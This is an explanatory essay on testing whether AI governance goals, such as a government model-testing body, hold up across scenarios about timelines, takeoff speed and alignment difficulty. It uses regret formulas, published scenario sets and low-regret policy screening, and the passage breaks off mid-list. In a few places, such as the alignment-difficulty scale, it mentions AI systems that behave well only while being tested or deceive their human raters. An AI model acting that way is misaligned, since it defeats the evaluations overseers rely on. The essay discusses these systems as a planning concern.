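# Testing whether AI governance goals hold up across different AI futures

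## What it means for a goal to hold up across scenarios

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies, politics and institutions, in both companies and governments, that shape how societies develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the field is preparing for transformative AI, which does not exist yet. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Luke Muehlhauser defined it in 2020 as software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No law can ensure by itself that this transition goes well, so people who work on the problem choose intermediate goals, which are nearer-term outcomes that should make the transition go better. One such goal is a government body able to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day.

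Whether a goal improves the transition depends on facts that nobody knows yet. The research organisation Convergence Analysis calls these strategic parameters, meaning features of the world that change which actions help. A scenario gives each chosen parameter a particular value, often with a narrative that connects the values, and a scenario set is the group of scenarios used to test a goal. Three common parameters are timelines (how long it will be until transformative AI exists), takeoff speed (how quickly AI then goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it), and alignment difficulty (how hard it is to make very capable AI systems reliably do what their developers intend).

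Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty all affect how useful the testing body would be. If transformative AI arrives in two years, a body that needs three years to hire its staff will be too late. If takeoff is fast, the body may approve one model in spring and by autumn have to test a far stronger one with tests written for the first. If alignment is hard, the tests could be the only warning anyone gets, assuming they can catch a system that behaves well only while being tested. They would mostly confirm what developers already knew if alignment is easy. To keep such reasoning manageable, planners divide each parameter into a few levels, such as short, medium and long timelines.

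### The value of a goal in one scenario

Flood planning illustrates the logic with less speculation. A coastal town has money for one flood project and does not know what weather the next thirty years will bring. It can build a sea wall for $40 million or a flood-warning system for $5 million. Its planners consider three scenarios: mild weather, storm surges, and inland cloudbursts. The table gives illustrative benefits in millions of dollars, before costs.

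| Goal | Cost | Mild weather | Storm surges | Cloudbursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 40 | 0 | +100 | −20 |
| Warning system | 5 | +2 | +30 | +25 |

The wall has a minus sign under cloudbursts because it traps rainwater in the town.

Each number in the three scenario columns is a value difference, V(g,s), which measures how much better or worse scenario s turns out if the town achieves goal g than if it does not.

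V(g,s) = (value of s with g) − (value of s without g)

The value difference, V, compares outcomes with and without the wall within a single scenario. Storm surges are bad for the town whatever it builds, but the wall's V is highest in that scenario, so a goal can be most valuable in a future that nobody wants. V measures the value of the wall if it is built, not how likely the council is to get it built.

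People often run together four questions about a goal in a scenario:

- Does it help at all? The sign of V(g,s) gives the answer.
- By how much? That is the size of V(g,s).
- Was it worth its cost? It was if V(g,s) − c(g) is above zero, where c(g) is the cost in the same units. For a governance goal the cost includes staff time and political goodwill as well as money.
- Was something else better? The measure here is regret, the gap between the net value of what the town chose and the net value of the best option available in that scenario.

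In symbols, with h running over every option, including doing nothing at zero cost:

regret(g,s) = max over h of [V(h,s) − c(h)] − [V(g,s) − c(g)]

The warning system helps in every scenario, but that answers only the first question, and the answers to the others vary by column. In mild weather it helps a little (+2) but loses 3 million after its cost, so doing nothing would have been better by 3 million. Under storm surges it helps a lot and nets 25 million, but the town still has a regret of 35 million because the wall would have netted 60 million. Under cloudbursts it nets 20 million, and no other option does better.

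### Four meanings of "robust"

A robust goal is one that performs acceptably across a stated scenario set, and people disagree, often without noticing, about what counts as acceptable. At least four meanings are in use:

1. The goal is better than every alternative in every scenario.
2. The goal is never harmful: V(g,s) does not fall below zero in any scenario.
3. The goal is good enough in most scenarios, where the planner fixes beforehand what "enough" and "most" mean.
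4. The goal has small regret everywhere.

The town's warning system fails on the first meaning because the wall does better under storm surges. It passes on the second, unless the planner counts cost as part of the harm, in which case the 3 million lost in mild weather makes it fail. It passes on the third if the threshold is a net gain of 15 million in two of the three scenarios. On the fourth, the result depends on whether the planner considers the largest regret, 35 million, small. A claim that a goal is robust therefore means little unless its author says which meaning applies. Formal decision rules define each meaning precisely enough to rank goals.

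The claim also depends on the scenario set. Had the planners never thought of cloudbursts, the sea wall would have passed as "never harmful".

The most robust goal is not always the best one. The wall is not robust in any of the four senses (its regret under cloudbursts is 80 million). But if the town knew that storm surges had an 80% chance and the other two scenarios 10% each, it should build the wall, because the wall's expected net value would be 38 million, against about 22 million for the warning system. Robustness matters most under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that links actions to outcomes. Convergence Analysis similarly says that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but concedes that most strategies will work only in some, so someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

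### Why the search began

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Muehlhauser wrote for, is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 its staff estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. They recall in Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome because the field was so young.

By 2020 Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grants, had found few goals in AI that he could confidently call beneficial. His example of technology governance at its best was the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. There was little doubt that this was good. But tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by letting states with lower safety standards take the lead.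 Faster AI development might bring growth and calmer politics, or it might leave too little time to prepare. In such cases he doubted both whether anyone could achieve the goal and whether achieving it would be good or bad. He called the second doubt "sign uncertainty".

Open Philanthropy used a numerical example to show how the risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. If a grant of 1 million dollars has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every 25,000 dollars. If 20 percentage points of probability then move from doing nothing to doing 100 units of harm, the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, and each unit costs 50,000 dollars. A funder that makes long-shot grants can tolerate many that achieve nothing,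 but far fewer that backfire. This discount put many governance goals below the funder's bar.

Muehlhauser named only a few goals that met this standard, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. Otherwise, he funded training and advice, research into which goals were worth pursuing, and people who might later use that research.

Several months later he was no more hopeful. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with others who had been in the field for years, and he reported very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He and several others had tried to settle such questions, with little success. One reader argued that the work was more neglected than intractable, because a serious attempt would have produced lists of plausible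 goals, scenario plans, tests of planning assumptions and tabletop exercises, and there was very little of any of these. The two diagnoses are compatible, but the reader's is more useful because it includes specific things to try. Convergence Analysis later took up scenario planning in response to the same lack of clarity.

### How far apart the forecasts still are

Forecasters still disagree, most of all about timelines, so planners cannot yet drop most of their scenarios and prepare for one.

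The best-known short-timelines view belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The largest single piece of evidence for the forecast was a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

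The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) and the public, provides long-term forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expected large effects by 2040 but disagreed widely about speed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

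These groups are dating different events. Lee (2026) compares their definitions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* and points out that the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction. The wording of a question can also matter a lot. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the date at which respondents saw a 50% chance differed by 56 years between two questions that sound nearly alike, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

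| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to an all-human team | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Expert panel, definition as in Lee | AI that beats a top-10% expert on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
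| AI Impacts survey, as in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, as in Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated | 50% chance by 2098 |

Definitions explain only part of the spread. The milestones in the second and third rows are fairly similar, but the forecasts differ widely, from a chance of about one half before 2028 to a median of 2050. Forecasters' different assumptions may also contribute. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who expects governments to slow it down could give a later date without disagreeing about the technology.

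Neither camp's forecasting record is strong enough for a planner to ignore the other camp. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. That counts against long timelines, but eighteen months of progress is only an indirect test of a predicted date in 2050. The panel also answered in April and May, before the METR report.

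The short view has a problem too, because its forecasts keep changing. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median for that milestone up from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August three separate methods gave similar dates, and the group felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the METR estimate implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

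Takeoff speed is uncertain even within a single forecaster's model. Brendan Halstead simulates the time between fully automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Because he thinks his model leaves things out, he caps that time at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability. In a quarter of cases, he also sets a minimum of six months.

More debate may not close these gaps. Convergence Analysis cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists argued about AI risk for months. They had incentives to persuade one another, but they disagreed about as much at the end as at the start.

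In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if the decisive events come later.

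## Choosing the scenarios to test against

A planner who follows Mowshowitz's advice needs at least two scenarios, one where the decisive events come in 2027 and one where they come later. Other parameters matter too, and the number of possible scenarios multiplies with each one. To keep the number manageable, people who build scenario sets list the parameters that might matter, keep those that change which action is best, divide each into a few levels, discard contradictory combinations, and choose a few of the remaining scenarios that differ from one another.

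### From a list of parameters to a grid

A planner can decide whether to keep a parameter by asking whether knowing its value would change what she does. Nobody knows which company will release the best model next spring, but the answer should barely affect the design of a government testing body. AI timelines do change the best action, because the body needs three years to hire its staff.

The best place to divide a parameter into levels is where the best action changes. Dividing timelines at three years, rather than using a single band of "under five years", separates a two-year timeline, in which the testing body comes too late, from a four-year timeline, in which it has a year to work.

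Combining k parameters with m levels each gives m^k scenarios. With three levels each, three parameters give 3³ = 27 scenarios and six give 3⁶ = 729. At ten minutes per scenario, a planner could judge one goal in all 27 in four and a half hours, but judging it in all 729 would take about three working weeks. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through scenarios by hand at around four to six parameters.

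Researchers who exceed that limit have to leave some combinations unexamined. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law, as described by Convergence Analysis, had parameters that allowed 486 combinations. The two researchers mostly examined one parameter at a time, so they could have missed effects that appear only in combination. For example, someone might generally prefer artificial general intelligence to arrive in twenty years rather than five, and alignment to be easy rather than hard, but prefer the earlier date if alignment turns out to be easy. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations, from which they extracted four scenarios using an expert survey and a computer.

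The planner can discard contradictory scenarios much faster by checking pairs of parameters instead of whole scenarios. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations because each parameter has three levels, so she has only 135 cases to check. Each contradiction she finds removes 81 of the 729 scenarios, or fewer if an earlier contradiction has already removed some of them.

### How 512 combinations became five scenarios

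The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, documented each of these steps for a scenario set it built between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, although the published tables list only 22. They then looked for parameters that were as causally independent as possible. For instance, they dropped job losses as too far "downstream", because these depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. They also dropped public belief in AI consciousness as too far upstream, because it would matter mostly through its effect on the chance of a treaty.

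Nine parameters remained, and CFG turned each into a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know a method of alignment that still works when humans can no longer judge the AI's output?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
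- Is any single developer at least a year ahead of all others?
- Can anyone download a very large model, one trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, signed a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous development?

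Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG's staff reviewed pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They published four exclusions. They excluded an arms race without automated AI research because they doubted that governments would race for smaller gains, and failed alignment without automated research because weaker systems would pose less danger. They also excluded worlds where one developer has a year's lead over everyone, America leads China by less than a year, and no treaty exists. The fourth exclusion was worlds where powerful downloadable models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale.

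Applied strictly, these four exclusions still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the next step, when the staff discussed which broad stories policymakers most needed to see and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten. CFG acknowledges that this step was a matter of judgement. Another team could have started from the same nine questions and chosen different stories.

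Feedback from 20 experts, chosen to exclude anyone with direct ties to industry, then changed some of the drafts. CFG had assumed an arms race would end in open conflict, but the feedback persuaded its staff that a long standoff was also possible, so they wrote both endings.

The finished set appears in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. It has five scenarios with two endings each:

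- **Plateau:** AI reaches technical limits and remains useful mainly for narrow tasks.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious AI incident slows development and leads to attempts at international control.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete through state-backed projects.
- **Take-off:** automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

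CFG presents the five scenarios as the product of two key variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control development. But two variables with two values each make only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share a combination. A planner who copied only the variables would lose distinctions in the full stories, such as whether governments cooperate.

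### Three questions and eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems in government, started with far fewer parameters. Their article appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, and Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a full reprint. They ask three questions:

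1. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long period, with systems that are excellent at some things and poor at others?
2. Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
3. Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using AI widely and copying American advances later?

The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight worlds. Each question is included because its answer changes what Washington should do. If superintelligence is possible, even a narrow lead could be decisive, so huge investment in the most advanced models makes sense. Otherwise, the money may do more good spreading existing AI through the economy. If copying is hard, the government should guard the chips, data and expertise behind the leading models. If copying is easy, secrecy achieves less, and getting American systems into use abroad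 becomes more important.

Eight worlds are few enough for an official to consider one by one in an afternoon, but they include only extreme answers to each question. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that copying might be only somewhat hard, or that China might take a middle path, and suggest handling such cases by assigning probabilities along each axis.

### A ten-level scale of alignment difficulty

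Some parameters do not divide naturally into two. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides alignment difficulty into ten levels, building on an informal scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Each level corresponds to the kind of work that would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system plainly bad goals |
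| 2 | Careful training on human ratings of the system's behaviour |
| 3 | Human ratings plus simulated ratings from other AI systems |
| 4 | AI help for people who supervise work they could not judge alone |
| 5 | The same, improved by AI systems that research better supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects the system's internal processes for deception |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems to learn how misalignment arises |
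| 8 | A theory, worked out beforehand, of how AI systems generalise from training |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that replaces deep learning, the basis of today's systems |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The most important breaks come after levels 3 and 7. Beyond level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system that earns perfect human ratings has probably learned to deceive its raters. Beyond level 7, Martin assumes that systems suddenly become so capable that earlier methods stop working and experiments on them are no longer safe. The follow-up article *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) uses the same breaks to separate easy, medium and hard bands.

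The band affects which tests the testing body can trust. In the easy band, it could rely on scores for truthfulness and on how often a model refuses dangerous requests. In the hard band, even long, realistic simulations combined with inspection of the model's internals might falsely reassure the body, which could then approve a system it should have stopped.

The scale ranks the levels without measuring the distances between them. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, and he is unsure of parts of the ordering. It would therefore be misleading to average the levels or to treat a move from 2 to 4 as equal to a move from 6 to 8. People can also disagree about the level because they disagree about how powerful an aligned system must be to protect the world from unaligned ones. Someone who thinks a modest system would be enough may choose a lower level for that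 reason alone.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) combines the scale with timelines to compare three broad strategies. Its main timeline bands are under 5 years, 5 to 20 years and over 20 years, though it sometimes treats extremely short timelines separately. Combining the three bands with the scale's ten levels gives 30 combinations.

### What each set leaves out

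| Set | Parameters | Scenarios | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Nine yes-or-no questions, presented as two key variables | 5, with 10 endings | Abrupt takeoff as a separate parameter; powerful open models without mass misuse; likelihoods |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Limits of AI progress, ease of copying, China's strategy | 8 | Timelines; alignment difficulty; middle cases; other rivals |
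| Martin and colleagues | Timelines, alignment difficulty | 30 combinations | Separate levels for takeoff speed and ease of copying; worlds where cooperation is impossible |

Leaving out a scenario can bias the test of a particular goal. CFG accepts that powerful downloadable models could plausibly exist without mass misuse, but it dropped such scenarios because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Restricting these models would give up the most benefit and prevent the least harm in the scenarios CFG dropped, so the restriction will look better against CFG's set than it should. One Plateau ending shows benefits from open models, but only from older or smaller models.

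Takeoff speed is another gap. CFG considered a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, but dropped it as a separate parameter because it would mostly raise the chance of misalignment. That reason is too narrow for anyone planning an institution, because such a jump would also leave the testing body no time to write new tests, even if the system were well aligned.

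The sets also differ on which worlds are possible. CFG excludes an arms race without automated AI research, but in two of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, China races even though AI progress levels off. Including such worlds seems safer, because governments race based on what they expect a technology to do and may learn its limits only later. Martin and colleagues assume that good-faith dealings with China are possible. This lets them compare strategies on equal terms, but their grid cannot test how a goal would fare if the assumption were false.

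Convergence Analysis holds that no single set of parameters is correct for every purpose. Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds are a reasonable start for testing export controls on chips because they vary how easily China can catch up. They are a poor choice for the testing body because its value depends heavily on alignment difficulty, which they do not vary. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control over AI but do not make it an axis. They suggest adding a distinction between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence if superintelligence comes within reach.

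### Parameters that move together

The combinations in a grid are not equally likely, though giving each one a cell can make them seem so. Martin and colleagues argue that longer timelines generally go with slower takeoff, because taking longer to get from today's AI to transformative AI implies more gradual progress. Harder alignment also tends to go with weaker defence relative to attack, since it makes it harder to build AI systems that people can trust to defend them.

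Suppose that short and long timelines are equally likely, and so are fast and slow takeoff. If timeline and takeoff speed were independent, each of the four combinations would have a 25% chance. But if takeoff is fast in 80% of short-timeline worlds and 20% of long-timeline worlds, the chance of a short timeline with a fast takeoff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. An emergency team that costs 30 units, and is worth 100 in that combination and nothing in the others, would then have an expected benefit of 40 units, compared with 25 under independence. A planner who wrongly assumed independence would therefore reject a team worth funding.

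A planner who refuses to assign probabilities still has this problem. Requiring a goal to succeed in "most scenarios" means counting each scenario equally, and the emergency team would fail that test because it succeeds in only one of four.

A long timeline does not guarantee a slow takeoff, though. The argument from a gradual climb concerns the period before transformative AI, while takeoff, as used here, begins at roughly human-level ability. Martin and colleagues themselves describe how a long delay could end in rapid progress. If a moratorium stopped research but chips kept improving, developers could run new algorithms on much faster hardware once the moratorium ended. The set should therefore still include a long timeline with a fast takeoff, but with a lower weight.

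### Scenarios that are too alike

A second scenario adds a new test only if it changes the value differences, V(g,s), enough to alter the planner's ranking of her goals. Otherwise, including it just gives more weight to the first scenario's ranking, however different the two stories are.

The coastal town's sea wall shows the effect. Its net values were −40 million dollars in mild weather, +60 million under storm surges and −60 million under cloudbursts, an average of about −13 million. If the planners split storm surges into northern and southern storms with identical effects, they learn nothing new about the weather, but the average over the four scenarios rises to +5 million. With four kinds of storm, it rises to about +23 million, which exceeds the warning system's 19.5 million.

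CFG tried to avoid duplicates by merging combinations whose differences didn't matter for decisions. Even so, several of its scenarios start the same way and diverge only after some event. In Arms Race and Diplomacy, for example, progress in automating AI research follows the same path until 2027. A goal whose whole benefit arrives before then would score much the same in both, so for that goal they count as roughly one scenario. After a first round of scoring, a planner can look for such duplicates by comparing each scenario's column of scores. If the goals fall in the same order and by similar margins in two columns, she can merge those scenarios or replace one.

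### Goals that change the odds

AI policy often affects which scenario arrives, whereas a sea wall does not affect the storms that flood planners prepare for. Sullivan and Feldman note that tighter export controls can make it harder for China to catch up, and the difficulty of catching up is one of the axes they use to define their scenarios. They also expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back.

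A table of value differences misses this effect. Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s if nobody pursues goal g, q(s) its probability if someone achieves g, and B(s) the value of the scenario without g. Before costs, the expected effect of the goal is:

Σ q(s) × V(g,s) + Σ [q(s) − p(s)] × B(s)

The term before the plus sign is the improvement within each scenario. The term after it is the gain or loss from making some scenarios more likely and others less likely. This second term can't be calculated from V, because V doesn't include how good or bad a scenario is to begin with.

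Suppose a government is considering a large national AI project that is worth +20 units in a race with a rival power and +5 in calmer conditions. The race itself has a value of −100, and calm has a value of 0. If the chance of a race stays at 30%, the project's expected value is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 units. If the project alarms the rival and raises that chance to 50%, the expected improvement within scenarios grows to 12.5 units, because a race, where the project is most useful, has become more likely. But the extra risk of a race subtracts 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so the total is −7.5. The government should therefore not start the project, even though it helps in every scenario and would pass as "never harmful".

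The problem is worst when a goal is one of the parameters. Half of CFG's 512 original combinations include a binding international agreement, so the planner couldn't use the full grid to test the goal of achieving one. She would have to remove that parameter and treat the agreement as her goal.

If a strategist builds scenarios only from parameters she cannot influence, her strategy will not change their odds. Which parameters qualify depends on who she is, because, as Convergence Analysis points out, a parameter that is fixed for one actor may be one that another can change. A small charity can do almost nothing about rivalry between the United States and China, while the White House partly creates it. Convergence Analysis also describes a different approach by Clarke and colleagues, who mapped how 26 parameters affect one another and the risk of catastrophe. In their model, a strategy is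 a change to one parameter, and its effects spread from there. The model therefore accounts for how a strategy shifts the odds, but it takes a great deal of work to build, and Convergence Analysis doubts that such a diagram can capture the forces involved accurately.

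## No-regrets and low-regret screening

A model like that of Clarke and colleagues takes months to build, and even a modest grid takes hours to fill in. A planner with forty candidate goals and one week can start with a quicker screen. She asks whether each goal would be worth pursuing even if the risk that motivates it never appeared, and calls those that pass no-regrets goals. The screen is attractive because she doesn't need to estimate when transformative AI will arrive or how likely disaster is, which people in the field disagree about.

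### The test and its origin in climate policy

The idea comes from climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, used the term in its second assessment, completed in 1995. It called a measure for cutting emissions "no regrets" if its benefits, excluding those to the climate, at least equalled its cost to society. These benefits included lower energy bills and cleaner local air.

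Planners preparing for climate change then borrowed the term. Stéphane Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) gives the example of fixing leaks in water pipes. The repair prepares a city for drought and usually pays for itself in saved water even if the climate stays the same.

Let s₀ be the scenario in which the motivating risk never appears. A goal g is no-regrets if

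V(g,s₀) ≥ c(g)

and low-regret if

V(g,s₀) ≥ c(g) − L

where L is the largest loss the planner would accept. Minimax regret, a rule for ranking goals, uses "regret" for the gap to the best available option, but here the planner compares the goal only with doing nothing.

In the coastal town, s₀ is mild weather. The warning system loses 3 million dollars there, so it fails the no-regrets test. It still counts as low-regret if the town can accept that loss, which works like an insurance premium. The system nets at least 20 million dollars in either kind of dangerous weather, so it is worth having if the chance of such weather is above 3/23, or about 13%. Choosing a low-regret goal therefore depends on a probability, though a rough estimate may be enough.

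Economists often question measures that are said to pay for themselves, because they would expect someone to have adopted them already. The explanation may be a hidden cost or an obstacle, as when a landlord would have to pay for insulation that lowers only the tenant's bills. A government testing body faces such an obstacle, because its findings would benefit everyone and no single company has reason to pay for them. A planner who can't identify an obstacle should recheck her cost estimate, since she may have missed a hidden cost.

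### The Institute for Progress list

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made the most detailed use of the idea in AI policy. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, which could mean slowing it down. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and five colleagues responded on 6 August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). They found good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less evidence about how far automation would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. They were also unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations that the government would be unlikely to regret.

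Their companion article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, sets five criteria. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. have low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
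5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Only criterion 3 resembles the climate test, and it is looser. A measure that costs 5 million dollars and achieves nothing could pass because it is cheap. One that costs 500 million and brings 50 million in clear benefits could also pass, although it would fail under the formula. The other criteria mostly screen out measures that backfire.

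Fist and colleagues present 23 recommendations in seven areas.

| Area | Numbers | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1–2 | Companies publish data on automated research; Congress requires disclosure of risk management and protects whistleblowers |
| State capacity | 3–5 | Fund the federal testing centre; clarify which agency does what; gather intelligence on foreign AI and on spies in US companies |
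| Risk management | 6 | Write guidelines, including thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Verification | 7–12 | Found a consortium to develop ways of checking how others use AI chips; provide test hardware, prizes, a pilot data centre and research funds; monitor foreign computing power |
| Resilience | 13–14 | Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats |
| Competition with China | 15–21 | Tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; stop the copying and theft of models; track chip sales; build power supply and data centres |
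| Diplomacy | 22–23 | Work on guidelines and verification with China and with other countries' AI institutes |

The paper gives two reasons to prepare: the direct risks of automated research, and a political backlash that could produce hasty measures such as broad bans on data centres. This complicates the choice of s₀, because voters might turn against AI even if automated research proves harmless, and some preparations would then still be useful. A planner has to specify which risk is absent before applying criterion 3.

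### Two recommendations under the five criteria

Fist and colleagues argue for the measures without scoring each one against each criterion. Scoring two of the measures shows how much screening can resolve.

| Criterion | Fund the testing centre | Extend the US lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous development only | Passes | Doubtful |
| 2. Little slowdown in spread | Passes | Passes in the US, fails in China |
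| 3. Cheap or useful without the risk | Passes | Depends on the measure |
| 4. Fair to the cautious | Passes if all companies take part | Depends on who is more cautious |
| 5. Little scope for misuse | Passes with a reservation | Uncertain |

The testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. The paper recommends that Congress give it at least $84 million a year, in line with an earlier proposal for 184 staff. It also recommends giving CAISI a direct line to a senior official and the power to place staff inside frontier AI companies.

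CAISI passes criteria 1 and 2 because it would test and advise, and the recommendation gives it no power to hold back a product. It also does well on criterion 3 because it would still help other agencies deal with biological, cyber and financial risks from AI even if automated research never became dangerous. That work has not been given a dollar value, so nobody can apply the strict formula yet. But CAISI would cover its annual budget if it cut the yearly chance of an $8.4 billion disaster by one percentage point.

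It does less well on criteria 4 and 5. If companies can refuse to host government staff, the cautious ones may accept the burden while their rivals avoid it. CAISI would also sign contracts with the leading companies, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams, which could bring it too close to the firms it examines. The proposal describes $84 million as a minimum, with substantially more expected for a coordinated response to automated research. Planners who approve the small centre should therefore also consider that it might become a large one.

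The case for extending the US lead over China starts from estimates that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that American models are about eight months ahead. On this view, the lead could grow to more than two years, and a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

That figure needs more support than the paper gives it. The paper cites an industry estimate that countering "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, would add about seven months to the current lead, bringing it to about 15 months. Tighter export controls would add "several months", and the paper gives no figure for new data centres. Those two measures would together have to add more than nine months.

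The controls also do poorly on criterion 1, because they keep a company from using advanced chips for medical imaging as well as for dangerous research. The result on criterion 2 depends on whether slower adoption in China counts against a measure. The authors do not say, though they argue that better tracking of chips would allow more exports to allies. The result on criterion 3 depends on how much American chipmakers would lose in sales and how much a technological lead is worth in a world without dangerous automated research.

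Criterion 4 raises the hardest question. The export controls put Chinese developers at a disadvantage whether or not they are careful. This favours the more cautious side if the United States would use a longer lead to make its systems safer, but it may not if the United States would keep racing. China might also respond by racing harder. In *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND warns that a huge American project to build AGI might have this effect. His warning is about a crash programme, not export controls, so it applies here only in part. It is still enough to make "low-regret" a doubtful label for the controls, because they can help in one scenario and harm in another.

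Some measures in this area are less contested. Recommendation 19 calls for guidelines to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft, and for a secure government facility to test them. The paper cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a proof-of-concept data centre. Companies have valuable property to protect even if AI research never becomes fully automated, so this measure could pass the screen on its own. Screening the whole area at once would either reject this measure along with the export controls or accept the controls because of this measure's merits.

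### "No-regrets" at the Capitol

The term can also be used without any such test. On 18 September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports strong agreement on "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring a confident forecast of how AI will develop.

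After the meeting, the organisers listed six policy options:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, and choose signposts that show when dangerous abilities are near;
- build government capacity to test AI systems and set safety standards;
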